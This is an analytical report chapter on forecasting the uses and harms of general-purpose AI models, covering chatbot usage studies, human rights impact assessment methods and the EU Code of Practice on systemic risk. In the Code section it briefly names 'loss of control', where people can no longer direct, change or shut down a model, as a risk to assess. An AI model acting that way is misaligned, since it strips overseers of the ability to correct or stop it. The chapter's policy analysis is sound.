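Dramatic misuse reveals little about ordinary use, which an assessor also needs to predict. OpenAI and outside economists conducted the largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025). They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them.

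Nearly 80% of the conversations involved practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), looking for information, or writing. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%.

Besides bad uses, OpenAI's 2019 announcement had predicted some good ones: writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. Writing has been a large use, but OpenAI did not mention teaching or everyday advice. A "dialogue agent" is a kind of product, but an assessor needs to know what people will talk to it about.

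Other products are used very differently. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic examined a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and a million exchanges between the model and business customers' software. Computing and mathematical tasks made up a third of the conversations and nearly half of the business exchanges. *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from OpenRouter's service, which passes requests to models from many companies. Role-play accounted for about half of the tokens processed by freely downloadable models.

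These shares aren't strictly comparable, because the ChatGPT study counted messages rather than tokens, and long role-play sessions use up tokens quickly. But the gap between 0.4% and half is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. Users seem to choose models partly by what each one permits, so a developer that uses another company's figures to predict how its own users will behave could be badly wrong.

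Developers' risk reports concentrate on dangers that would not show up in a survey of ordinary use. OpenAI's April 2025 policy for its most dangerous capabilities, for example, tracks help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI that improves itself. This focus is defensible, since one successful attack with a biological weapon could do more harm than millions of bad essays. The reports also cover problems such as self-harm, discrimination and invented facts, usually by testing whether a model gives a forbidden or wrong answer to a single request.

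This testing is less suited to harm that builds up over a long relationship. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. A developer that looked only at percentages could overlook these people. Human rights assessors have had to decide how far to weight their tests by such shares.

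The usage studies also have gaps. The ChatGPT sample left out people who said they were under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned, two groups that a risk assessor would particularly want to know about.

### How accurate impact predictions are in other fields

AI developers may be no worse at predicting impacts than anyone else. Environmental assessors have been doing it since the 1970s, usually for one known project in one known place. Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) compared predictions in Australian impact statements with later measurements. It covered only numerical predictions that someone had monitored, which excluded most of them. Their average accuracy was 44%, measured by how close the actual impact came to the predicted one. Predictions were less accurate where the impact was worse than expected (33%)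 than where it was as expected or milder (53%).

Tennøy, Kværner and Gjerstad (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Assessment Predictions*, examined 22 Norwegian cases and found that assessors often failed to make clear to decision-makers how uncertain the predictions were.

Forecasts of use can be just as poor. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. Rail lines carried on average about half the passengers predicted. For half of the road projects, actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20%. Planners knew what people would use a railway for but still misjudged how many people would use it. Some may have forecast high traffic to help a project win funding. A developer choosing its own release date has a similar incentive to expect little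 harm.

AI researchers had to predict the effects of their work on a large scale in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, both good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of 300. Some authors named specific uses and the people they might affect, while others made general remarks or wrote mainly about technical benefits such as efficiency. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors discussed benefits more readily than harms. The conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

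Neither study checked the statements against later events, so the studies show how willing researchers were to make predictions but not how accurate the predictions were. Testing them would be difficult, since a method in one paper may reach the public years later as a small part of a large model. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) argued that researchers would anticipate more if they considered a wider range of people, including those who never use the system. For example, the women whose photographs Grok altered did not have to be Grok users.

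### Which kind of error each case was

In these cases the developers usually anticipated the broad kind of harm. OpenAI's 2019 list included abusive text and spam, which covers medical spam. Racist role-play is closer to a failure of imagination. OpenAI had expected people to generate abuse to publish, but had apparently thought less about people who wanted it for their own entertainment. The belief that GPT-3 would stay inside the company was another such failure, and it affected the training data. As in court, whether a misuse counts as foreseen depends on how broadly it is described, and almost any misuse counts if "abusive content" is a specific enough description.

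Developers more often misjudged how common a harm would be or when it would occur. OpenAI expected GPT-2 to help propagandists and spammers in 2019, when it was barely good enough for them, and then prepared GPT-3's safeguards around influence operations while people were using the model for other things. Google's staff worried in 2021 that people would become emotionally attached to chatbots, but developers did not know how many people this would affect until hundreds of millions were using the products. A longer list of harms would not have corrected these errors, but OpenAI corrected some of them by starting with a small group of users, watching what they did, and changing its rules.

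Grok's undressing of real people was a known risk that xAI left largely unaddressed. The evidence is strong, because xAI's rules named the misuse, campaigners had warned of it months earlier, and X's reports on its own risks did not mention Grok. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but took no effective measures, and the risk stayed much the same through four annual reports. Meta can still contest these preliminary findings.

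Better forecasting would have done little for the people in the photographs, because nobody outside the company had the power to delay the editing tool until it had safeguards. The DSA requires a report before launch but does not make the platform wait for the Commission's approval, and the UK's Act requires the platform to send its assessment to Ofcom only if Ofcom formally asks for it.

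## Human rights tests on a sample of possible uses

A developer that can't list every use of its model can still test it on some of them and ask what the results would mean for people's rights. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for a newsroom task in 2025. They took their criteria from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe how any company should look for harm to people. In the same year, a group based mainly at the University of Bologna set out a formal method for covering many uses at once.

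### What the Guiding Principles expect of a company

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding, but they apply to companies of every size and sector. Under them, a company should publish a human rights policy, carry out due diligence, and help to repair any harm it has caused or contributed to. Due diligence means assessing the company's effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked, and telling outsiders what it has done. The company does this itself, with help from human rights experts and after consulting people it might affect. It should do this before a new activity or a major decision such as a product launch, and at intervals afterwards.

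The assessment is meant to identify "specific impacts on specific people", which a model's developer can't do before release. But under the Principles, companies with too many suppliers or customers to examine each one should find the general areas where the risk to people is greatest, and start there. A model developer could do the same with its customers, choosing fields such as health advice or recruitment for closer study.

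The company should judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and how fully the victims can be restored to their earlier position. One of these can be enough to make a harm severe. Ordinary risk management weighs probability alongside severity, but the United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) explains that severity must predominate for human rights, and that low probability alone does not justify delaying action on a severe risk. The company therefore can't exclude a use only because it is unlikely. If it can't deal with every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe and those that delay would make permanent.

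### Causing a harm, contributing to it, or being linked to it

What a company has to do about a harm depends on its part in it. The guide gives examples of each possibility:

- **Causing.** A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers of some races. It has to stop, and put right the harm it has done.
- **Contributing.** An internet company gives a government data about its users, and the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents. The company has to end its own contribution, use whatever influence it has to reduce the remaining harm, and help to put things right.
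- **Being directly linked.** Medical institutions use scans to identify female foetuses, which leads to abortions in favour of boys. A company connected to this only through its product should use its influence over the institutions, but it doesn't have to compensate anyone.

The scans example is the closest of these to the case of a general-purpose model, because a scanner has many good uses and the customer chooses the bad one. A developer that rents out a model will usually be linked in this way to what its customers do with it. In the imaginary benefits office, the office would cause the harm if its clerks stopped opening letters that the tool had ranked low. The supplier might contribute to the harm by selling a tool that encouraged this, and the AI company behind the model would probably only be linked to the harm.

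For software, it is hard to distinguish contributing to a harm from being linked to it. *A Human Rights Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, by the corporate responsibility consultancy BSR, counts a company as contributing if it has "facilitated, enabled, incentivized, or motivated" someone else's harmful act. Taken literally, "enabled" would cover nearly everything anyone does with a model, including the scanner. Contributing must therefore require something more, such as promoting the harmful use, or learning of it and leaving out an obvious safeguard. The Principles support this reading, since they count a company's omissions among its activities. By this test, xAI's launch of Grok's image editing looks like a contribution, because campaigners had already warned of the abuse.

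A developer's role can also change between products. BSR points out that OpenAI is a supplier, a model developer and a deployer. When its own chatbot gives a member of the public dangerous advice, OpenAI is serving that person directly and may have caused the harm. Its influence over other users also varies, and is weakest once it has published the model for download.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued guidance on due diligence for AI companies in February 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance uses the same three categories and lists foreseeable use or misuse among the information a company might gather. Both documents are guidance, so an assessment under either gives no outsider the power to delay a release.

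### The Berkeley framework

The framework comes from Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*. It has three steps.

1. **Choose the tasks.** The assessor starts from a field in which people use the model, works out who does what there, and looks for tasks in which the model's output could affect someone's rights. The assessor favours tasks that are common, that affect many people, or that affect vulnerable people, such as judging how much help a disabled person needs.
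2. **Design the measures.** The assessor defines what a bad output would be and counts how often the model produces one, as a stand-in for likelihood. A score for how bad each output is stands in for scale, and differences between social groups help to show scope. There is no measure for whether anyone can put the harm right, because that depends on the organisation using the model.
3. **Read the results right by right.** For each right, the assessor rates scale, scope and likelihood, and now also considers whether anyone could repair the harm. To judge likelihood, the assessor combines how often the model fails with how often people do the task.

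Raman and colleagues tried this on political news. In a televised debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers collected 14 news reports from outlets including Fox News, Reuters, Russia Today and *The Haitian Times*. They asked five models to write a headline for each report, using 12 versions of the instruction. They chose headlines because newsrooms already use models to write them and many readers read only the headline. They left out xAI's Grok because its answers were rarely coherent.

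The researchers first considered the right of access to information. About 53% of the headlines said outright that Trump's claim was false, 28% cast doubt on it less directly, and 18.5% left it uncorrected. The researchers also counted how many of the uncorrected headlines mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, since such headlines could stir up hostility towards Haitians. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

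| Model | Headlines leaving the claim uncorrected | Share of those mentioning ethnicity | Share of all headlines doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude corrected the claim more often but increased the scope of the risk when it failed, because it had the largest share of uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity. The last column suggests otherwise, since Claude left so few headlines uncorrected that it produced fewer of these than any model except GPT-4o.

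The second right was freedom of thought, which a model might undermine by slanting the news. The researchers rated each model-written headline on a political scale from left to right and compared it with the one the outlet had published. The models clearly strengthened the original slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini strengthened it most often (5.8%) and Claude least often (0.5%). All five models mentioned ethnicity much more often than the published headlines did.

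The researchers then rated the use of language models for this task as a whole:

| Right | Scale | Scope | Likelihood | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Medium | High | Medium | Limited |
| Freedom of thought | High | Medium | High | Limited |

It is unclear how the measurements led to these ratings. The likelihood for freedom of thought was rated "high" although the slant rarely changed, and this rating seems to be based on the mentions of ethnicity. The framework has no rule for how large a percentage must be to count as high, so another team could rate the same figures differently.

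The measurements also have weaknesses. The two researchers who labelled a sample of headlines by hand agreed well with each other, but the keyword method that labelled the rest matched them only 79% of the time. That error rate of about a fifth is larger than the 12-percentage-point gap between the best and worst models. One headline given as an example of a failure to correct is about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and doesn't mention pets.

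The study shows that a model can be tested for its effect on a particular right, and that the choice of model matters. But it took 14 articles and a set of specially designed measures to cover one task, in one language, after one event. Raman and colleagues say that the measures would need substantial changes before anyone used them in health care or education. They say they chose the narrow focus deliberately, because a company assessing its own product needs conclusions only about that product. This reasoning works well for a newspaper, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have to repeat the exercise for every field it considered important.

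### Replacing the unknown use with a family of scenarios

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which an assessor first states the model's general purpose, then lists types of setting in which people might use it and several scenarios for each type. For a model that writes legal texts, one type might be judges' decisions, with scenarios for summarising documents, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments. The assessor then describes each scenario's features, lists the legal duties and rights involved, and decides whether the scenario promotes each right (helps people to enjoy it) or demotes it (prevents them from enjoying it).

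Small changes in a scenario can change the answer. Suppose a university uses AI to help award scholarships:

- If it asks for students' consent and stores little data, the scenario promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity.
- If it doesn't ask for consent but is open about how the system works, and awards the money by income, the scenario promotes social assistance and demotes privacy.
- If it does the same but awards the money by academic record, the scenario promotes reward for merit and demotes privacy.

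Where rights conflict, the assessor ranks them for that scenario. The ranking can change as new facts emerge, since a lawyer may accept a general rule and still make exceptions to it. Ferrigno and colleagues also propose a score for each scenario. In a ranking of *y* rights, the right in position *x* is worth *y*/*x* points. The scenario gains those points if the assessor ends up favouring the right and loses them if the assessor demotes it.

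One of their own examples shows a problem with the score. In a deadly pandemic, a developer trains a system quickly on patients' records without their consent. Privacy ranks first and public health second. Demoting privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2 points and favouring public health adds 2/2 = 1 point, for a total of −1. To minimise legal risk, the developer is supposed to design the model for the set of scenarios with the highest total, so it would leave this one out, even though under the same method public health should prevail.

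The score also leaves out how often each scenario occurs, and an assessor who split one scenario into two similar ones would count it twice. More fundamentally, points for one right can make up for the loss of another. The UN's guide for companies rejects this, saying that a benefit in one area can't cancel a failure to respect human rights in another. European courts do allow governments to limit some rights for a good enough reason, which is closer to what Ferrigno and colleagues have in mind. Their method is still an outline, with the full formal model and the software left for later work. The list of scenarios is probably its most useful part, because it gives a developer something definite to test and lets critics point out what is missing.

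*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and their possible effects on fundamental rights.

The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, has a broader method called HUDERIA, which also covers risks to democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in 2024 as non-binding guidance. The assessor looks for risk factors in the system's development and planned use, involves the people it may affect, rates the possible harms, and writes a plan to reduce them. The ratings use scale, scope, reversibility and probability, much as Berkeley's do. HUDERIA gives more weight to consulting people than either of the other methods, but it doesn't supply ready-made tests of a model's output, and it depends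 heavily on the context of use. A developer could combine the three methods by drawing up a family of scenarios, measuring the model's behaviour in the most serious ones, and consulting the people affected in each.

### Choosing what to test: an illustration

No developer can test every scenario, so each must choose which ones to test. The invented figures below show ten uses of a chatbot, how many of every 10,000 requests each accounts for, and how bad one failure would be for one person, rated from 1 to 10. For simplicity, the model fails equally often in every use.

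| Use | Requests per 10,000 | Severity | Requests × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Health questions | 800 | 6 | 4,800 |
| Looking up facts | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Drafting emails | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Everyday translation | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Writing computer code | 700 | 2 | 1,400 |
| News headlines | 250 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Ranking CVs | 150 | 7 | 1,050 |
| Sorting benefit letters | 90 | 8 | 720 |
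| Translating asylum claims | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Translating asylum claims ranks last of the ten uses because it is rare. It would have to be more than 50 times as common to overtake tutoring. If all ten uses were equally common, it would rank first, because a mistake could send someone back to danger. Raman and colleagues cite a report that errors in AI translation have led to asylum applications being rejected.

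The result depends heavily on the severity scale. On a scale that stops at 10, a wrongly refused asylum claim counts as only ten times as bad as a clumsy email. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the asylum use would score 100,000 and come first by a wide margin. Nobody can measure such a ratio precisely. The Guiding Principles avoid this problem by putting severity first, so an assessor would look at asylum claims, benefit letters and CVs before tutoring, however popular tutoring was.

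The order matters because it determines how many tests each use gets. If the developer runs 1,000 tests and divides them in proportion to the number of requests, the asylum use gets one. If the model mistranslates 5% of claims, that one test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. With 100 tests for each use, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.6%. Frequency is a poor guide to where to look for grave harm, though it is still useful for estimating the total harm afterwards.

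The studies of real chatbot use showed that another company's figures are a poor guide to these frequencies, so the developer needs records of its own users.

### Estimating the uses that nobody has listed

Once people are using the model, a simple statistical method can estimate how much of their use the developer's list leaves out. It is known as the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good, who published it. The share of future use that will fall outside every type seen so far is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of records:

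share of unseen use ≈ types seen once ÷ records

This is because the next request is in much the same position as a record removed at random from the log. The chance that the removed record was the only one of its type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of records.

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 requests into 400 types of use, and 60 of those types occur once. About 60 ÷ 10,000, or 0.6%, of future requests will be of a type not yet on the list. If the service handles 50 million requests a day, that is about 300,000 requests a day.

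The estimate has several limits:

- It needs records of real use, so a developer can't make it before anyone has used the model. A trial with a small group of users would supply some records, but the public may behave differently.
- It assumes that people will go on using the model as they did when the records were made. A new feature, such as Grok's button for editing photographs, can change that overnight.
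- It depends on how finely the developer sorts the requests. If "writing a letter" becomes dozens of types, such as "writing to a landlord about damp", many more types will occur only once. With 1,200 such types in the same log, the estimate would rise to 12%.
- It says nothing about severity. The unseen 0.6% could consist of wedding speeches, or it could include a new way of deciding who gets housing.

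A developer could reduce the last problem by having people read every request that is the only one of its type. The example has only 60 of these, and they are the best available clue to the types of use missing from the sample. A company that lets anyone download its model has no log of requests to read.

### Can anyone read a rights harm off a model?

Wang and colleagues' objection to assessing a model by itself also applies to rights, and Raman and colleagues largely agree with it. They think the risks arise from people and technology together, so failing to correct a false claim about tax policy may matter less than failing to correct one about a minority.

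Testing a sample of uses can still give a lower bound on how often a model fails. Suppose one use accounts for 1% of requests and the model gives a seriously wrong answer to 2% of them. Then at least 0.02% of all requests get a seriously wrong answer, whatever happens in the untested uses. At 50 million requests a day, that is at least 10,000 seriously wrong answers daily. A developer therefore doesn't need to know every use before deciding that a fault is worth fixing.

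This argument gives a lower bound on wrong answers, but not necessarily on harm. The bound holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones and the estimate of how often people ask them is sound. Even then, someone may catch a mistake before it causes harm. If editors corrected nine out of ten of the headlines left uncorrected in the Berkeley study, the share reaching readers would fall from 18.5% to about 1.9%. The developer can measure how often the model fails, but usually only the newspaper knows how good its editors are. EU law leaves part of the job of checking such safeguards to certain deployers, through their own fundamental rights impact assessments.

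Readers can also easily mistake a lower bound for an estimate of the whole. A developer that tests ten uses and finds few problems has learned nothing about other uses. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking important risks even when they can't yet measure them. A simple way to do this would be to publish a list of untested uses with the test results.

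## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess the large-scale harm these models could do, whatever customers use them for. The Act states this duty briefly. The *Code of Practice* (2025), which Nuria Oliver, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts wrote for the European Commission, gives companies a detailed way to fulfil it. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can comply in other ways. Signing does not by itself prove that a company obeys the Act.

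The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk".

### Which models carry the duty

Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack, as EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, explains. They must also report serious incidents. Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

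1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of the harm it does, or could do in a "reasonably foreseeable" way, to people's fundamental rights, to public health, safety or security, or to society at large.
3. It can spread at scale through the products that people build on the model.

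Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, points out that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are easy to confuse. The first concerns the source of the risk, and the second its effect on the market.

In the Act's rules for general-purpose models, "reasonably foreseeable" describes effects, rather than misuse as in its rules for high-risk systems, so a provider doesn't have to foresee which customer will cause the harm or with what product. This suits a model whose uses are unknown, but providers, like courts, still have to decide how broadly to describe the harm.

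The Act identifies these models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each did 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would reach that number in less than twelve days. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a candidate for such designation.

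The amount of computing is a convenient trigger because the provider knows it before release, whatever customers plan to do with the model, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed the chapter would apply to five to fifteen providers. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add other tests.

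### Finding the risks without knowing the uses

A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It then fully assesses each model before putting it on the market, and repeats the assessment if something important changes, including how people use the model.

Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to carry out such attacks, or makes accidents more likely.
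- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on computer systems on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The list resembles the seven outcomes in American biology policy because both give reviewers a few grave results to start from. But a signatory must also list other risks the model could pose in the areas named in the Act's definition, such as public health and fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic.

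To do either job, the provider looks at facts about the model in place of its unknown uses. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" (tendencies to behave in a certain way) and 13 "affordances" and other circumstances, such as access to tools or the way the provider releases the model. For example, without knowing who might carry out a cyberattack, a provider can test whether its model finds and exploits software flaws (a capability) and whether it does so without being asked (a propensity). The provider also knows whether the model can run commands on a computer, and whether anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards.

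Some of the 13 circumstances do depend on use, including the number of users, the vulnerability of the people or places affected, and use of the model for tasks it does badly. The provider of a new model has to guess at these.

### Scenarios and tests

For each risk it has identified, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code lets the provider decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. In one scenario, a few people with ordinary programming skills might use a model to find a flaw in hospital software, write an attack and run it against fifty hospitals at once. A tester can then check which of those steps the model makes easier.

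The provider also gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, from research papers, records of past incidents, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public. Technology assessors would recognise most of these methods.

The provider must then test the model, and testers must try to bring out its full abilities, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is. They must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse it, and must give it the tools and software that the provider plans for it or knows that customers use with similar models. This covers some downstream uses, but only those someone has already thought of. For the rest, the provider must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour.

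The Code suggests at least 20 working days for testing most risks. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

The provider next estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or in figures. It might estimate a 0.1–1% chance each year of a cyberattack costing between €1 billion and €10 billion. The average yearly loss would then be between €1 million and €100 million. The provider can't use such a wide range to decide precisely how much to spend on safeguards, but the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises providers) can see from it how unsure the provider is. The Code sets no probability below which a provider may ignore a risk.

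To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider defines risk "tiers", mostly according to what the model can do. A model that explains known software flaws might fall in a low tier, and one that finds new flaws by itself in a higher tier. The provider describes the safeguards each tier requires and allows a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A company should find it easier to forecast its own models' abilities than what other people will do with them. OpenAI, for example, got the timing of GPT-2's misuse wrong by several years.

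If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model, hold it back or withdraw it. These requirements are stricter than those for a data protection impact assessment, where an organisation must consult the regulator if a high risk remains but may still be able to go ahead.

The weakness is that the provider chooses the limits. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so a provider could redraw the tiers whenever a new model approached the top one. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which would make this awkward but not prevent it.

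The Code also says who in the company should do the work. Signatories can meet this commitment by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this part still needed clarifying and offered providers a checklist.

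### Reporting and monitoring

The provider must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. The report gives the provider's reasons for accepting the risks and the conditions that would invalidate them. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The provider must also state its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. Requiring these assumptions is one of the Code's better ideas, because the AI Office can later compare them with what people did.

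The provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. It can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it has given the AI Office an interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

After release, the provider collects complaints, watches public forums and collections of malicious software, and may analyse its own logs in ways that protect privacy. It must update the report if the model's use changes materially, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. Serious incidents have deadlines of their own:

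| Incident involving the model | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the last rule, a provider must report a serious breach of people's rights even if it never assessed the risk of one.

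### How the named risks differ from the others

Once a provider has identified a risk as systemic, it must do much the same work on it whether or not it is one of the four, so the four differ from other systemic risks mainly in how they are identified.

| | Named risks | Risks found by open search |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to assess it? | Always | Only if the provider decides that it is systemic |
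| Scenarios, tests and estimate | Required | Required after that decision |
| Test of acceptability | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Independent evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Required after that decision, with exceptions |

In the open search, the Code requires a risk to have all three features of the Act's definition. The first, that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, is the hardest for a risk to people's rights to meet. Suppose the AI company in the imaginary benefits office example considers whether its model might cause offices to overlook letters from people writing in their second language. The harm could spread through many products, and might well be significant across thousands of offices. But the British benefits department sorts its letters with BART, a tiny model, so the company could argue that the risk is not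 specific to the most advanced models. It could then drop the risk without writing a scenario or running a test.

By the same argument, a provider probably would not have had to assess whether people would use its model to undress others in photographs, since cruder tools had done this for years. The EU has separately banned tools made for that use.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters published their third draft in March 2025. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, pointed out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to an optional one. The optional list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

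In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that employs Lazaro Cabrera, argued that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by counting only risks that result from a model's most advanced abilities. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the risks include bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, and systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its abilities.

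The Act's text partly supports each side. Its definition says that a systemic risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which the drafters could hardly ignore. But if lawmakers had meant to exclude any harm that a weaker model can also cause, they would have had little reason to mention discrimination. The Act's lead negotiators sided with the critics in a public letter to the Commission.

CDT added that bias can grow with a model's abilities, citing research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. One line of research can't show that discrimination generally increases with ability, but it undermines the assumption that risks to rights are unrelated to advanced capabilities.

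The drafters had said that other laws were better suited to these risks. CDT replied that those laws leave gaps. Most of the Act's protections apply only to certain uses, and the supplier of a high-risk system has to address only the risks it can reduce through its own design or instructions. The Digital Services Act's assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also objected that independent assessors would look only at the risks the provider had chosen, so they would miss any it had left out.

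The final text of July 2025 partly addressed this by removing the optional list. A signatory must now search for risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. It must also consider discriminatory bias as a model tendency and the ability to cause serious and persistent breaches of rights as a model capability. But the four named risks that every signatory must assess did not change, nor did the requirement that any other risk be specific to advanced capabilities. A signatory must therefore look for risks to rights but may conclude that none meets that requirement. Of the four named risks, only harmful manipulation touches on rights, because its description mentions exploiting people based on characteristics such as race or religion.

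According to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the drafters cut back the detail on how to assess systemic risk in the final text and relied more on general principles. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency.

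### The case for a short list

CDT and other groups and experts summarised the arguments against them in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Besides the narrow reading of the definition, there were two. One was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a Code that followed those frameworks would be easy to adopt. The other was that risks to rights show up more clearly in finished systems than in models, so the companies that build those systems can deal with the risks better.

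The first of these is mainly a reason for companies to like the Code. The second is more serious because it concerns what a provider can find out before release. A provider can test whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, regardless of who uses it. It can also measure bias in the model's answers, but not whether anyone loses a benefit as a result. *EU AI Act*, the comments on the first draft by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned that considering only the model, without its context, might be the wrong way to handle the risks with the most recent evidence behind them.

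That doesn't explain the drafters' list. The compulsory risks include harmful manipulation, even though a provider can't easily show before release how far its model would manipulate a population, since the effect depends on the audience, the platform and whoever runs the campaign. They don't include child sexual abuse material, although a provider can search its own training data for it and often nobody else can.

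The two sides also mean different things by evidence. In its 2024 comments on the first draft, CDT complained that the drafters had put "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" ahead of harms that were already happening. There is more evidence of models discriminating than of anyone losing control of one for long. But evidence that a kind of harm occurs does not show how much of it a new model will cause. A reasonable compromise would be to require every provider to test for discrimination and publish the results, but not to estimate the total harm.

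### How much room the open search gets

Companies gave little attention to rights in their frameworks while the Code was being drafted. According to the joint letter, only one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

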